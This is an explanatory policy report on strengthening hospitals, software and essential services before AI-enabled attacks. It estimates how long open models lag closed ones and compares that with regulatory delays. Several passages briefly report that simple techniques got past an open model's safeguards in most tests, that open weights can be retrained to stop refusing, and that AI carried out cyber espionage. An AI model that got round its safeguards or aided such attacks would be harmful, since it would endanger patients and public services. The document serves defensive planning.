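# Strengthening society against AI-enabled threats before a major incident: the case for acting early

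## What hardening means and why its timing matters

Societal hardening means strengthening disease defences, software and essential services such as power and water so that AI-assisted attacks do less harm. Interest in it has grown as AI has become better at tasks that attackers need. The *Singapore Consensus* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), a statement of research priorities with contributors from 13 countries, reports that new models raised the number of vulnerabilities (flaws that an attacker can use) found in some critical software by more than 1,000%. On some tests of biological and chemical misuse, models now outscore experts with doctorates. The 2026 edition made societal resilience a separate branch of AI safety research because the growing number of incidents had shown that preventing harm at the source was not enough.

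*Hardening* means changing a system before an attack so that the attack is less likely to succeed or does less damage. For example, a hospital can harden its systems slightly by moving patient records off the network its visitors use. *Resilience* is a society's broader ability to resist a shock, keep working through it, and recover and adapt afterwards. A *major incident* is an event that kills many people or disables essential services across a region or country. *Early action* covers measures that a government or company adopts before the harm they address has occurred on a large scale, though smaller attacks of the same kind have often already happened.

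### Changing the model and changing the world around it

An AI model is the trained program behind a product such as ChatGPT. Its developer can train it to refuse dangerous requests, filter its inputs and outputs, or close the accounts of people who misuse it. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) calls such measures capability-modifying and contrasts them with adaptation, which means reducing the expected harm without changing which AI capabilities exist or who has them. The paper compares the two approaches to climate policy, where governments cut emissions and also prepare for the warming that will happen anyway. It cites an OECD estimate that 27% of climate finance goes to adaptation.

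A school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, shows the limits of a developer's own safety measures. OpenAI blocked the attacker's account eight months before the attack but did not alert the police, according to Novinky.cz's *S plánováním útoků pomáhala AI. Potvrzeno přes 70 mrtvých* (2026). The block limited what one person could do with one product, but it left the town and the police no better prepared for the attack, which killed eight people. No one can know whether a warning would have prevented the shooting, but a duty to alert the police would have been an adaptation in Bernardi and colleagues' sense.

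They give several reasons not to rely only on measures applied to the models. Training is getting cheaper, so a regulator would have to watch a growing number of developers. OpenAI's GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in computing in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. Safeguards can also fail, because users get round them with carefully built prompts, thieves may steal a model, and some developers release models with no safeguards at all. Restrictions also affect legitimate users, since a model that knows no virology is less useful to medical students as well as to bioterrorists.

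### One attack on a hospital, stage by stage

Bernardi and colleagues describe the harm as a chain. Someone develops a capability, it spreads, someone uses it, the use causes an initial harm, and that harm leads to a wider impact. Capability-modifying measures act on development and spread. Adaptation acts later, by avoiding the dangerous use, defending against the initial harm or remedying its consequences. Their running example is a company that receives spear phishing (deceptive emails written for a particular recipient). A hospital is a better example here because the wider impact can include deaths.

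Suppose a criminal group wants to lock a regional hospital's records for ransom, and it has an AI model that writes convincing messages in a colleague's style.

*Avoidance* makes the group less likely to try. The hospital can take staff names and direct addresses off its website, which leaves less information for the model to use. Governments can agree to trace and prosecute such groups across borders, which makes an attempt riskier for the group, and neither step requires changing the AI model.

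The group sends the emails anyway, and *defence* begins. A filter flags most of them. A nurse with some training reports one instead of opening it. The login system requires a second proof of identity as well as a password. Only a few accounts can open the whole records system, and each needs a colleague's approval to do so. Together, these measures keep the attempted attack from succeeding.

Then a clerk at the end of a night shift approves a login request he didn't make. The intruders encrypt the hospital's records, and the hospital now needs *remedy*. Offline copies let it restore the records without paying a ransom. If the attack has also disrupted the power supply, generators keep the ventilators running. Neighbouring hospitals take the ambulances under a plan they have rehearsed, and a compensation scheme spreads the cost.

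Bernardi and colleagues acknowledge that the boundaries between the stages are partly a matter of choice. Barriers inside the network, for example, are a remedy if the initial harm is the break-in, but a defence if it is the loss of the records. The framework is meant to help people think of measures, and Bernardi and colleagues do not rank them or make claims about which are worth having.

The stages follow the order in which measures take effect, but the hospital cannot buy them in that order. Generators and offline copies are used last, yet they only help if they are in place before the first email arrives. Most remedies are therefore hardening too. A few can wait, such as compensation, which a parliament can approve after the event.

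### Resist, absorb, recover, adapt

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) sorts measures by which of four functions they serve for a society under attack. The report is a scientific assessment that grew out of a 2023 intergovernmental summit, and it makes no policy recommendations. The four functions apply equally to the hospital and to an outbreak.

Measures that *resist* lower the likelihood or severity of a shock beforehand. In computing they include the second proof of identity and regular searches for flaws. In biology they include synthesis screening: checking orders for made-to-order DNA or RNA, and the customers placing them, for signs of danger. Measures that *absorb* keep critical functions going during the shock, as when a hospital cuts infected machines off from the rest, or when health officials detect an outbreak early and trace contacts. To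 *recover* is to restore normal function, from offline copies of data or from stockpiles of vaccines and antibiotics. To *adapt* is to change the system so that the next shock does less, for instance through incident reports that lead to new security requirements. (Bernardi and colleagues use "adaptation" for the whole enterprise, and "resilience" for a society's capacity to carry it out, so the same words cover different ground in the two works.)

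A single measure can serve several functions, and it can fail to serve them because of problems outside the organisation that paid for it. After Hurricane Sandy struck New York in 2012, the airports reopened fairly quickly, but flights were still delayed because road and rail disruption kept airline staff from getting to work. Similarly, a hospital with excellent backups would be unable to treat patients if its staff couldn't get there.

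Resilience is hard to measure before a shock. *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues, 2025) proposes indicators under three headings, which are vulnerability (background conditions such as heavy reliance on digital services), coping capacity (the means to respond in the immediate aftermath) and adaptive capacity (policies that reduce the risk over years). A trial on Australia using public data pointed to gaps in medical stockpiles, in screening of chemical and biological purchases and in the government's own cybersecurity practice. It produced no overall score. Nobody has defined how much resilience to AI risks is adequate, and many of the available figures were rankings, which show only how Australia compares with other countries. A finance ministry could use this kind of assessment to find gaps, but not yet to judge when it has spent enough on filling them.

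### Why an open release cannot be recalled

A *frontier model* is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. Developers usually keep these models on computers they control and let customers send requests over the internet. This lets them watch for misuse, close accounts and fix a fault for all users at once.

An *open-weight model* is one whose parameters, or weights, anyone can download, run and modify. The weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and they determine its answers. Once they are public, the developer cannot get them back. Hosting sites can delete their copies, which deters casual users, but people can keep private copies and post them elsewhere. The developer also cannot force anyone to install a fix, and users can retrain the model until it no longer refuses dangerous requests. Developers can instead filter dangerous material out of the training data. The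 *International AI Safety Report* cites research in which this filtering resisted such retraining ten times more effectively than defences added later, though it may also weaken useful abilities.

There are still good reasons to release weights. Researchers can inspect the model, hospitals can run it without sending patient data to another company, and people can adapt it to languages that large firms neglect. But open models catch up quickly, which limits the time available for hardening. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues estimate that they are 3 to 12 months behind the frontier, depending on the capability. If that gap holds, what only a few companies' models can do today will be available to anyone within about a year, and no company will be able to withdraw it. The AI policy researcher Helen Toner uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between the first demonstration of a capability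 and its wide availability, including to attackers.

### What had happened by December 2026

By December 2026 people had used AI in attacks on real computer systems and in preparing attacks that killed. AI companies' security analyses, summarised by Bengio, Clare and colleagues, indicate that criminals and state-associated groups use AI tools in cyber operations. An OECD monitor entry, *AI-Driven Cyberattacks Breach Government and Simulated Networks in UK and Canada* (2026), describes disrupted government services and data breaches in Canada after attacks attributed to AI, but the entry was written by software and is weak evidence by itself. The watchdog Tech Against Terrorism counts more than 30 public cases in which AI assisted terrorism or mass violence and links them to more than 70 deaths, according to Deutscher Präventionstag (2026), a German crime-prevention organisation. One alleged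 case is the car bomb that exploded near Delhi's Red Fort on 10 November 2025, killing 11 people by the count in Small Wars Journal's *ChatGPT as a Bomb-Making Manual* (2026). The Deccan Chronicle's *NIA: Red Fort Terror Module Used AI To Make IEDs* (2026) reports that investigators accuse members of the group behind it of using ChatGPT and YouTube to make explosive devices. However, the research described in the charges concerned rockets, not car bombs. AI has therefore been connected with mass killing, but it would be wrong to say that it caused 70 deaths. The public record contains no major cyber, biological or chemical attack that AI made possible. *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (2026), published in October by Stephen Casper and colleagues at the Belfer Center, still treats the first one as a future event and offers nine predictions about how it may occur.

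### The dispute over timing

People who favour acting now argue that defences take longer to build than the warning period will allow. According to the *International AI Safety Report*, some steps needed to protect AI models from theft, such as securing the supply of hardware, would probably take years. Yet open models may be only months behind the leading closed ones. Institutions are also slow to act even when the facts are settled. Bernardi and colleagues note that measures to reduce the harm from smoking came decades after it was widely understood.

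Road safety is the usual example of a society adapting well. Bernardi's essay *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI* describes how road deaths began to fall from around 1970, even as the number of vehicles kept rising, thanks to seat belts, crumple zones, speed limits and changing attitudes to drink-driving. But road safety is a poor precedent for waiting, because road accidents happen one at a time and in great numbers, so engineers and legislators could learn from each year's deaths and correct their mistakes. If the first incident a country learns from is an engineered epidemic or a week without electricity, it will already have suffered most of the harm it wanted to prevent.

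The argument against acting early is that defences built on guesses waste money and may protect against the wrong thing. Bengio, Clare and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma", in which policymakers who act too early can entrench measures that do not work, but waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed. They found little concrete evidence that most resilience measures work against AI-related harms. Some could even help attackers, who can use the same tools as defenders to find flaws.

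The attacks so far give this argument some support. A car bomb killed the victims in Delhi and a shooter killed those in Tumbler Ridge. Neither DNA screening nor better software would have saved them. Specialists also doubt that chatbots were decisive in such attacks. Rueben Dass, a terrorism researcher in Singapore, says in DW's *Could AI help al-Qaeda and other groups plan terror attacks?* (2026) that AI may give an attacker more information faster but is unlikely to make an attack more successful. In the same article, Adam Hadley, who directs Tech Against Terrorism, concedes that a determined person will find most information anyway, but argues that models help people who lack time, resources or ability get further, faster. Both could be right about bombs, but we can conclude little from their views about pathogens or power grids, where skill has been a greater obstacle and a single success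 could do far more damage.

The objection to guessing also applies much more to some defences than to others. A hospital with offline backups can refuse a ransom demand even if the gang didn't use AI, so the value of those backups hardly depends on a forecast. A detector built for one model's output may be worthless a year later. The two sides disagree most about defences that are slow to build, expensive and useful only if a specific threat arrives. For those, a government needs to know how long construction would take and how much warning it is likely to get.

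## Comparing the time available with the time defences need

A defence is in time if the people who need it have it before attackers can use the capability it guards against. A subtraction, with every term in months, makes the comparison explicit:

*slack = adaptation buffer − (time to recognise the risk + time to decide + time to build + time to reach the users who need it)*

Slack is the number of months by which the defence is in place before attackers have the capability. If it is negative, attackers have the capability for that many months before the defence is in place.

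### Estimating each term

The term *adaptation buffer* comes from Toner's essay *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, which argues against trying to restrict dangerous models indefinitely. The buffer exists because the cost of running a given task falls over time. Toner notes that a task that needs a world-class computing cluster can often run on a high-end gaming chip a couple of years later.

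The buffer starts when a capability is first demonstrated, but its end is harder to date. An open-weight release ends it only for people with suitable hardware, and the largest open models need more than a home computer. *Open-weight models*, a list of estimates by the research group Epoch AI, includes an August 2025 finding that models small enough for consumer graphics cards match the frontier within a year or less. A government worried about well-funded gangs should therefore treat the open release as the end of the buffer, while one worried about people working alone at home can allow a little longer.

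*Recognition* is the time from the first demonstration until a body with the power to act accepts that the risk is real. It can be short. In April 2026, two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, showed a large jump in hacking ability, and international warnings soon followed. Recognition can also come before the demonstration, which makes this term negative. Toner gives the example of OpenAI stating that its models were close to helping novices create known biological threats, and argues that work on defences should have started then.

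*Decision* covers the time between accepting the risk and having the authority and money to start. A company may need one budget cycle, while a government may need to pass a law and then write detailed rules. The best guide is how long the same institution took to make its last comparable decision.

*Building* and *reach* together make up the lead time, which is the time a defence takes from decision to working use. Past projects and suppliers' quotes give a fair idea of the building time. Reach is easier to overlook. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes how an open model attacked the Firefox browser through flaws for which its maker, Mozilla, had published fixes but not yet delivered them to users. The fixes protected users only once the update arrived. An estimate of reach also needs a cut-off, such as the date when 90% of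 hospitals have the defence, because a few may never install it.

The formula assumes that the stages follow one another. Where they overlap, as when installers train while the factory is still producing, the shared months count only once. Each term should also be a range, because a plan that adds up four optimistic figures will almost certainly run late.

### How long recent buffers have been

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, published its first public estimate of how far open models lag behind closed ones in hacking ability. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that the leading open models match closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. The lag in AISI's tests was 6 to 10 months through most of 2025.

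The lower end of that range comes from 70 tasks, such as finding a flaw in a website or working out how a program functions without its source code. The easiest tasks suit a technically minded person with little security experience, and the hardest usually require ten years of it. Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well as two closed models that were four months older. Another Chinese open model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, matched a closed model that was five months older.

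The upper end comes from simulated company networks. One requires a chain of 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far on average as Claude Opus 4.5, a closed model released just under seven months earlier. AISI treats this as weaker evidence because it has only a few such networks. A model may also stall because it loses track of a long plan, even if it has the hacking skill for the next step.

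In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that open models were four months behind the best closed models in general capability, using an index that combines many tests. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, also from Epoch AI, used a similar index for hacking. It estimated that GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, matched the level the best closed models had reached 6 to 7 months earlier.

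Part of the difference between these figures comes from what counts as catching up. For each day from January to late May, Epoch AI took the best open model and looked for the most recent date on which the closed leader was not clearly better. This standard was lenient, since an open model passed if it beat the closed one in at least 5% of resampled versions of the data. When Epoch AI required the open model to have a higher central score, the gap grew from four months to six.

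AISI and Epoch AI also calculate the lag differently. AISI subtracts one release date from another, while Epoch AI averages over every day, including days when the best open model is already getting old. This makes Epoch AI's general figure longer than a comparison of release dates would. The studies also measured different skills in different open models, so it is not surprising that their results differ by two or three months. AISI found that the lag in hacking has narrowed, while Epoch AI found that the lag in general capability has grown slightly, from three months to four.

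The true technical gap may be wider than four months. Epoch AI points out that open models tend to do worse on private tests, whose questions developers cannot prepare for, and that companies sometimes keep their strongest models unreleased. But a secret model gives a hospital no extra warning, because the buffer starts only when others learn what is possible. AISI's figures probably overstate the gap, because it did not tune the open models to get the best results from them, as a determined attacker could.

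All these estimates are also retrospective, showing how long ago closed models could do what open models can do now. AISI says its result does not predict when open models will match the jump of April 2026.

In April, Anthropic announced Mythos Preview as the first model able to build sophisticated attacks on software from start to finish by itself, and gave access only to trusted defenders. According to Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, they used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Four months later, in August, Z.ai released GLM-5.3. Fasano and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, found that GLM-5.3 also had strong abilities to build such attacks by itself, and that simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of their simulated tests.

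That buffer lasted about four months, which is shorter than Barry's 6 to 7 months for the same open model. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has a commercial interest in the comparison, but both findings can be true, because an index measures overall capability and Fasano and colleagues looked for one particular ability. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, described GLM-5.2 as probably the most capable open model for cyber operations at its release, yet far weaker than the strongest closed US models. An open model can be well behind the best closed ones and still be able to break into a hospital's computer systems, so the date when it gains that ability matters more to defenders than the average lag.

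Four to seven months is a reasonable planning range for cyberattacks. A health ministry cannot assume the same range applies to engineered disease, because AISI warns against extending its results to other capabilities.

### Where governments lose time

Policy lag, the time between credible recognition of a risk and a binding response in force, is often the largest part of the total time a defence needs. The path to a working rule can be split into five stages: scientific warning, official acceptance, law, detailed rules and compliance. Two cases show how the delay can occur at different stages.

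The European Environment Agency describes the history of asbestos in Britain in *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001). In 1898 Lucy Deane, a factory inspector, reported that asbestos dust was harming workers. In 1906 a London doctor told a government inquiry about a patient who had died of scarred lungs, the last survivor of ten people from the same workroom. The inquiry did not add the disease to those that qualified for compensation. The government officially accepted the danger only in 1930, when a government study found asbestosis, a scarring of the lungs, in 66% of long-serving workers at one factory.

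Regulations followed within a year, in 1931. They required manufacturers to control dust but did not protect the builders and shipyard workers who used the finished material. Inspectors had brought only two prosecutions under them by 1968. Researchers linked asbestos to lung cancer in 1955 and to mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the lungs, around 1960. After each finding, people argued again about whether the evidence was good enough. Britain banned blue and brown asbestos in 1985 and white asbestos in 1999.

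The lag was therefore 33 years to the first binding rule and 101 years to the ban. Asbestos shows that people can take a very long time to accept a danger, even if a law then follows quickly, and that a rule in force can still fail to protect most of the people at risk. It is a poor guide to how long an AI rule would take, because the disease appears decades after exposure and an established industry depended on the product.

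In the United States, the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) had the opposite problem. It requires operators of essential services to tell the government when hackers get in. The concern behind the act grew after the SolarWinds and Colonial Pipeline attacks, according to SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026). The Colonial Pipeline attack stopped a major fuel pipeline in May 2021, and the president signed the act on 15 March 2022, so gaining acceptance and passing the law together took less than a year.

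The detailed rules have taken far longer. According to the law firm Wiley's *CISA Reopens Comment Opportunity on Cyber Incident Reporting Requirements* (2026), Congress gave the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) two years to propose a rule and another 18 months to finish it. Even without delays, the final rule would have taken about three and a half years from the law's passage.

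CISA published its proposal in April 2024, only slightly late, but missed the October 2025 deadline for the final version. By then it had already moved its target to May 2026 (Inside Privacy, *CISA Delays Cyber Incident Reporting Rule for Critical Infrastructure*). It planned public meetings for March and April 2026 to get more feedback from industry, but called them off when its parent department ran out of funding (Davis Wright Tremaine, *CISA Seeks Additional Feedback on Cybersecurity Reporting Rules*, 2026). It held the meetings in June, more than two years after the proposal (Fein, Skeath and Leslie, *CISA Town Halls Signal Key Cyber Rule Changes Ahead*, 2026). The next target for the final version was September.

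The CIRCIA reporting rule went to the White House for review on 1 October 2026. Mascellino (2026), in *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*, found it still pending on 10 November, almost 56 months after CIRCIA was signed. PwC's *Cyber reporting for critical infrastructure* cites an estimate that the proposed rule would apply to 316,244 organisations in 16 sectors. Once it takes effect, they will have 72 hours to report a serious incident and 24 hours to report a ransom payment.

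Some of this delay was useful. Many organisations asked CISA to narrow the rule, reduce the paperwork and align it with other federal reporting duties, and a hurried rule might have brought the agency too many reports of little use. But the rulemaking stage alone has lasted almost eight times as long as a seven-month buffer. The US policy on DNA screening is also slow, with 29 months between the executive order and full force.

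### A 24-month defence against a 6-month buffer

Suppose a health ministry wants every hospital to have an isolated backup system for patient records, so that criminals using AI cannot destroy the records and the copies together. The figures below are invented, but they are optimistic compared with CIRCIA's. The second column of months shows how long the same programme would take if the ministry had done the preparatory work before anyone demonstrated the capability.

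| Stage | Months with no preparation | Months with preparation | Work done in advance |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Recognise | 2 | 1 | The ministry agrees which test result will count as proof |
| Decide | 9 | 2 | Lawyers draft the rule, hospitals comment, parliament grants the power to activate it |
| Build | 7 | 4 | A supplier tests the design and signs a contract to reserve production |
| Reach | 6 | 4 | The ministry ranks the hospitals and trains installers |
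| **Total** | **24** | **11** | |
| **Slack with a 6-month buffer** | **−18** | **−5** | |

Without preparation, attackers have the capability for 18 months before hospitals have the defence. A better estimate of the buffer would make little difference. A buffer of 4 months leaves a shortfall of 20 months, and a buffer of 10 months, the longest lag that AISI measured in 2025, still leaves 14. To finish in time, the ministry would have to start 18 months before the first demonstration, when its only evidence would be forecasts.

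Preparation removes 13 of the 24 months, and more than half of that saving comes from the decision stage. The shortfall now ranges from 7 months down to 1 over the same estimates, which is small enough for the length of the buffer to matter. The ministry can reduce the harm further by equipping the most important hospitals first. If installers reach them within a month, those hospitals will have the defence after 8 months and be exposed for only 2.

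Some of the work is hard to shorten this way. Each hospital has to install its system without interrupting care and then check that it can restore the records. Funding can pay for more installers, but a hospital with two IT staff still cannot do the work much faster. Preparation would not have solved all of CIRCIA's problems either. CISA could have settled more of the arguments about scope and overlapping duties before Congress acted, but drafting in advance would not have prevented the funding lapse.

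Some preparatory steps also cost more than others. Drafting a rule takes some lawyers' and officials' time, and an unused draft costs little to keep, but a supplier who keeps a production line free will want a fee every year. A draft can go out of date, particularly if it names a product. A rule that requires hospitals to restore their records within 24 hours will stay current longer than one that specifies particular software.

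The buffer can also be lengthened. Toner supports tests that reveal dangerous capabilities sooner and modest delays before companies release new capabilities openly. In the ministry's case, five extra months would close the gap for a prepared programme but leave an unprepared one 13 months short.

### Attackers may not use what is available

So far the comparison has assumed that attacks begin the day a capability becomes available. This is its weakest assumption, because criminals have to notice a new tool, learn to use it and find it more profitable than what they already do. Any time this takes gives defenders longer to prepare, so we can call it *uptake time* and add it to the buffer. The unprepared ministry would have just enough time if uptake took 18 months, and the prepared one if it took 5.

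There is good reason to think uptake time is sometimes long. *There's now a Cyber Weapon Index* (Sanabria, 2026) argues that opportunistic attackers want easy money and do not do extra work unless they have to. Years-old flaws still let them into plenty of systems. Writing in September, Sanabria had seen attackers use AI for deceptive emails, copied websites and parts of some operations, but had seen no increase in attacks through previously unknown flaws. A government that had expected a wave of such attacks as soon as the models could support them would have been wrong about the timing.

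But Sanabria also expects criminals to adopt AI quickly once it can carry out an entire attack, and models are getting closer to that. AI-run attacks are also getting cheaper. In AISI's tests, one run against a simulated network cost about $85 with the closed Claude Opus models and an estimated $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although the cheaper model got less far. A gang that can make dozens of attempts for the price of one has less reason to keep its old methods.

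Well-resourced attackers may not wait for open models. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) cites a large espionage campaign, reported by Anthropic in autumn 2025, in which AI did almost all the work. The spies used Anthropic's own closed model, so the buffer gave their targets no protection. Booz Allen also cites reports that suspected Chinese state actors used autonomous AI against several government bodies in an Asian country in August 2026. The company sells cyber defence and benefits from alarm, but the 2025 campaign alone shows that attackers can use a capability before it is openly available.

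The evidence from autumn 2026 is harder to interpret. October brought a burst of serious vulnerability disclosures, which some people called "Black October". *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) treats the burst as a reason to reconsider whether the risks of open models had begun to materialise. Lambert's best guess is that much of the activity came from people rushing to fix software, which would mean that defenders were also using the new tools. A flaw can also be disclosed without having been used in an attack. The burst came about two months after the release of GLM-5.3, but that timing alone does not show that criminals had adopted the model.

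Uptake time therefore depends heavily on the attacker. It may be a year or more for criminals who can still profit from old flaws, and zero or less for a state's hackers. It can also shrink suddenly. Toner warns that a new technique could abruptly make models that are already public much better at hacking, leaving almost no buffer. Once one gang succeeds, others can copy it quickly. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* quotes Papadatos, a critic of releasing dangerous capabilities openly, who observes that a ransomware crew can change its tactics in a week, which is faster than a hospital can change its own.

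A defence that is five months late could still arrive in time if attackers are plausibly slow to take up the capability, and a ministry might reasonably take that chance with its less important hospitals. Relying on every capable attacker to hesitate for 18 months is much riskier. The ministry would also need to know when the hesitation was ending, and the best evidence for that is prompt reporting of attacks. In the United States, CIRCIA was meant to provide this reporting, but until the final rule takes effect, only federal civilian agencies have to report incidents to CISA.

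## When rules came only after a disaster

A policy lag can end quickly after a disaster. Legislators pass bills within months that they had argued over for years, and companies stop fighting rules they had opposed. In *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation*, Carpenter and Sin (2007) say scholars commonly hold that new regulation follows tragedies and scandals. If regulation always works this way, governments will strengthen society against AI-enabled attacks only after one has killed many people, whatever the forecasts show.

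The management scholars Max Bazerman and Michael Watkins call a disaster a *predictable surprise* when it catches leaders unprepared even though they already had the information to foresee it. The American drug poisonings of 1937, the Texas blackout of 2021 and the COVID-19 pandemic all fit this description to some degree. In each case experts had identified the weakness beforehand, so we can ask why it had not been fixed and how much difference the disaster made.

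### Untested medicines, 1933 to 1962

In the early 1930s, an American company could legally sell a new medicine without checking whether it was poisonous. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) policed false claims under a 1906 law that did not require safety studies. To show Congress and the public what was still legal, FDA staff put together an exhibition that a reporter named "The American Chamber of Horrors". FDA's *Part II*, a chapter of the agency's own history, lists among the exhibits a radium tonic that slowly killed its users and an eyelash dye that permanently blinded at least one woman.

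Reformers brought a replacement bill to Congress in 1933, and interest groups fought over it for the next five years. The groups had settled most of their disagreements by 1937, according to *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (Ballentine, 1981), but Congress had still not passed the bill.

In June 1937, a salesman for the S.E. Massengill Company in Tennessee reported that customers wanted a liquid form of sulfanilamide, a drug for streptococcal infections that patients had been taking safely as tablets and powder. The company's chief chemist found that it dissolved in diethylene glycol, a poisonous chemical used as antifreeze. The company checked the mixture's flavour, appearance and smell, named it Elixir Sulfanilamide and sent out 633 shipments. The elixir killed 71 adults and 34 children, according to The Scientist's *The Elixir Tragedy, 1937*, though other counts differ slightly.

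The first reports reached the American Medical Association on 11 October. The FDA put nearly all of its 239 field inspectors and chemists on the search, and they and local officials recovered all but about six of the 240 gallons. The FDA could seize the product only because it was mislabelled, since the word "elixir" implied that it contained alcohol and it did not. If Massengill had called it a "solution", Ballentine explains, the agency would have had no authority to seize it.

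President Roosevelt signed the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act on 25 June 1938, less than nine months after those first reports. The deaths affected both the act's timing and its contents. Congress added a section requiring manufacturers to show the FDA that a new drug was safe before selling it.

Twenty years later this section kept thalidomide off the American market. Thalidomide was a sedative that caused thousands of severe birth defects in Europe and Australia. A company had applied to sell it in the United States, but Frances Kelsey, the FDA official who reviewed the application, was still asking for better evidence that it was safe when doctors abroad discovered the birth defects.

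The news from abroad then helped another stalled bill through Congress. The Drug Amendments of 1962 are best known for requiring companies to show that a drug works. That requirement had little to do with thalidomide, which was an effective sedative but very dangerous to unborn children. The bill's supporters already had their proposal, and they got the votes to pass it after the disaster. The episode also shows that a country can tighten its rules after a disaster that happened mostly elsewhere.

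### The Texas power grid, 1989 to 2021

Texas had a longer run of warnings. After a freeze in 1989 shut down power plants, regulators recommended better protection against the cold, but their advice was not binding and owners gradually stopped following it. Another freeze in February 2011 forced the state's grid operator, ERCOT, to impose rolling blackouts for more than seven hours. Federal investigators quoted by BNN Bloomberg (2021) found that many of the generators that failed in 1989 failed again in 2011.

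The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes and enforces reliability standards for the power industry, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves them. FERC has no authority over ERCOT, but NERC's standards do apply in Texas, as Hart Energy reports. In August 2011 the two bodies published 26 recommendations for the electricity industry. Their report *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages in Texas* (2021) singles out several that could have helped prevent the 2021 blackout. Plant owners should have maintained their insulation and pipe heating and worked out what temperatures each plant could withstand. Grid companies should have identified the gas facilities that needed protection from emergency power cuts.

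In September 2012 NERC took up a proposal for a mandatory winter standard. NERC's *Project 2013-01 Cold Weather Preparedness SAR Recommendation and Lessons Learned* (2013) records that more than 200 people joined an online meeting about the draft on 20 March 2013. Two weeks later NERC staff told the drafting team that two NERC committees wanted the work to stop. The committees blamed the 2011 failures on companies not sharing what they knew, and thought a new voluntary guideline would deal with that. The team's five members, all from power companies, recommended dropping the standard and noted that most of the industry agreed.

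Cost was another objection. *FERC/NERC report on 2018 cold snap finds mandatory generator standard needed* (Whieldon, 2019) reports that some companies thought winter protection would pay off too rarely to justify the expense. This may be true for the owner of one plant, who would pay for the insulation while households suffered most of the harm from a blackout. The argument is much weaker for a state, which has to count both the expense and the harm.

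Texas legislators also did little. They passed a law telling the state regulator to analyse emergency plans and make recommendations, but it had little effect, according to The Regulatory Review's *Electricity Problems Are Bigger in Texas* (2021). In January 2014, generators owned by Luminant, the state's largest electricity producer, failed more than a dozen times in 12 hours. The state had already fined Luminant $750,000 for its failures in 2011, according to The Texas Tribune (2021).

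In January 2018, cold weather disabled 15,600 megawatts of generation in the south central United States. Operators avoided forced power cuts, but losing one more large plant could have made them necessary. Of the 21 companies that lost generation, eight had no plan for winter. In July 2019, FERC and NERC staff recommended a mandatory standard, six years after NERC dropped the first one.

NERC was still developing it in February 2021, as Insurance Journal's *Texas Leaders Failed to Heed Warnings About Vulnerability of Power Grid* (2021) reported during the blackout. Early on 15 February, so many plants had failed that ERCOT's operators had nine minutes to prevent a further collapse that could have blacked out the whole Texas grid. They prevented it by cutting off customers, and by that evening the cuts had reached 20,000 megawatts, more than a quarter of the state's record winter demand.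 More than 4.5 million people lost power, some for as long as four days in freezing weather. The state's final count was 246 deaths, nearly two-thirds of them from hypothermia, according to The Texas Tribune (2022). Analysts at the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas estimated the cost to the Texas economy at $80 billion to $130 billion.

FERC approved the first mandatory cold-weather standards later in 2021, but they came out of the inquiry into the 2018 near miss rather than the blackout. The blackout led to a Texas winter-protection law in June 2021 and to stricter federal standards, which FERC approved in February 2023. NERC had proposed giving existing plants 60 months to comply. FERC ordered a shorter period because, as JD Supra reports, the industry had known about the problem since at least 2011.

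By the end of 2023 the industry was resisting again. NERC's members voted against tightening the rules further, according to Utility Dive (2023). The members could not agree on a revision, so NERC's board eventually had to use its own authority to approve one.

If NERC had gone ahead with a standard in 2013, it might have taken full effect in mid-2020, only months before the blackout. That estimate allows about two years for approval, as with the standard recommended in 2019, and the five years that NERC later wanted for compliance. The standard would have covered power plants but not gas wells. Freezing equipment caused 44% of the plant failures across Texas and its neighbours in 2021, but problems with the gas supply caused another 27%. A standard would probably have made the blackout smaller, though it might not have prevented it.

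### An exercise four months before COVID-19

In August 2019, the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) ran a four-day pandemic exercise called Crimson Contagion, in which a new strain of bird flu spread from person to person around the world. The exercise involved 19 federal departments and agencies, 12 states and 87 hospitals. In the scenario, officials expected 110 million Americans to fall ill, according to HuffPost.

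HHS's *Crimson Contagion 2019 Functional Exercise After-Action Report* (2020) describes serious gaps that the exercise exposed. HHS was supposed to lead the response but had no mechanism for giving tasks to other departments. It would need more than $10 billion as soon as scientists identified the new strain, but a flu pandemic did not count as a major disaster under federal law, so HHS probably could not draw on the main disaster relief fund. American factories could not make enough masks, needles or medicines, and imports would not fill the gap because other countries would be trying to buy the same things.

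HHS had a draft of these findings by October, marked for official use only. On 9 December, Robert Kadlec, who ran the exercise, asked the participants to turn solutions into written policies and plans. On 30 December, the government's disease control agency learned of the outbreak in China.

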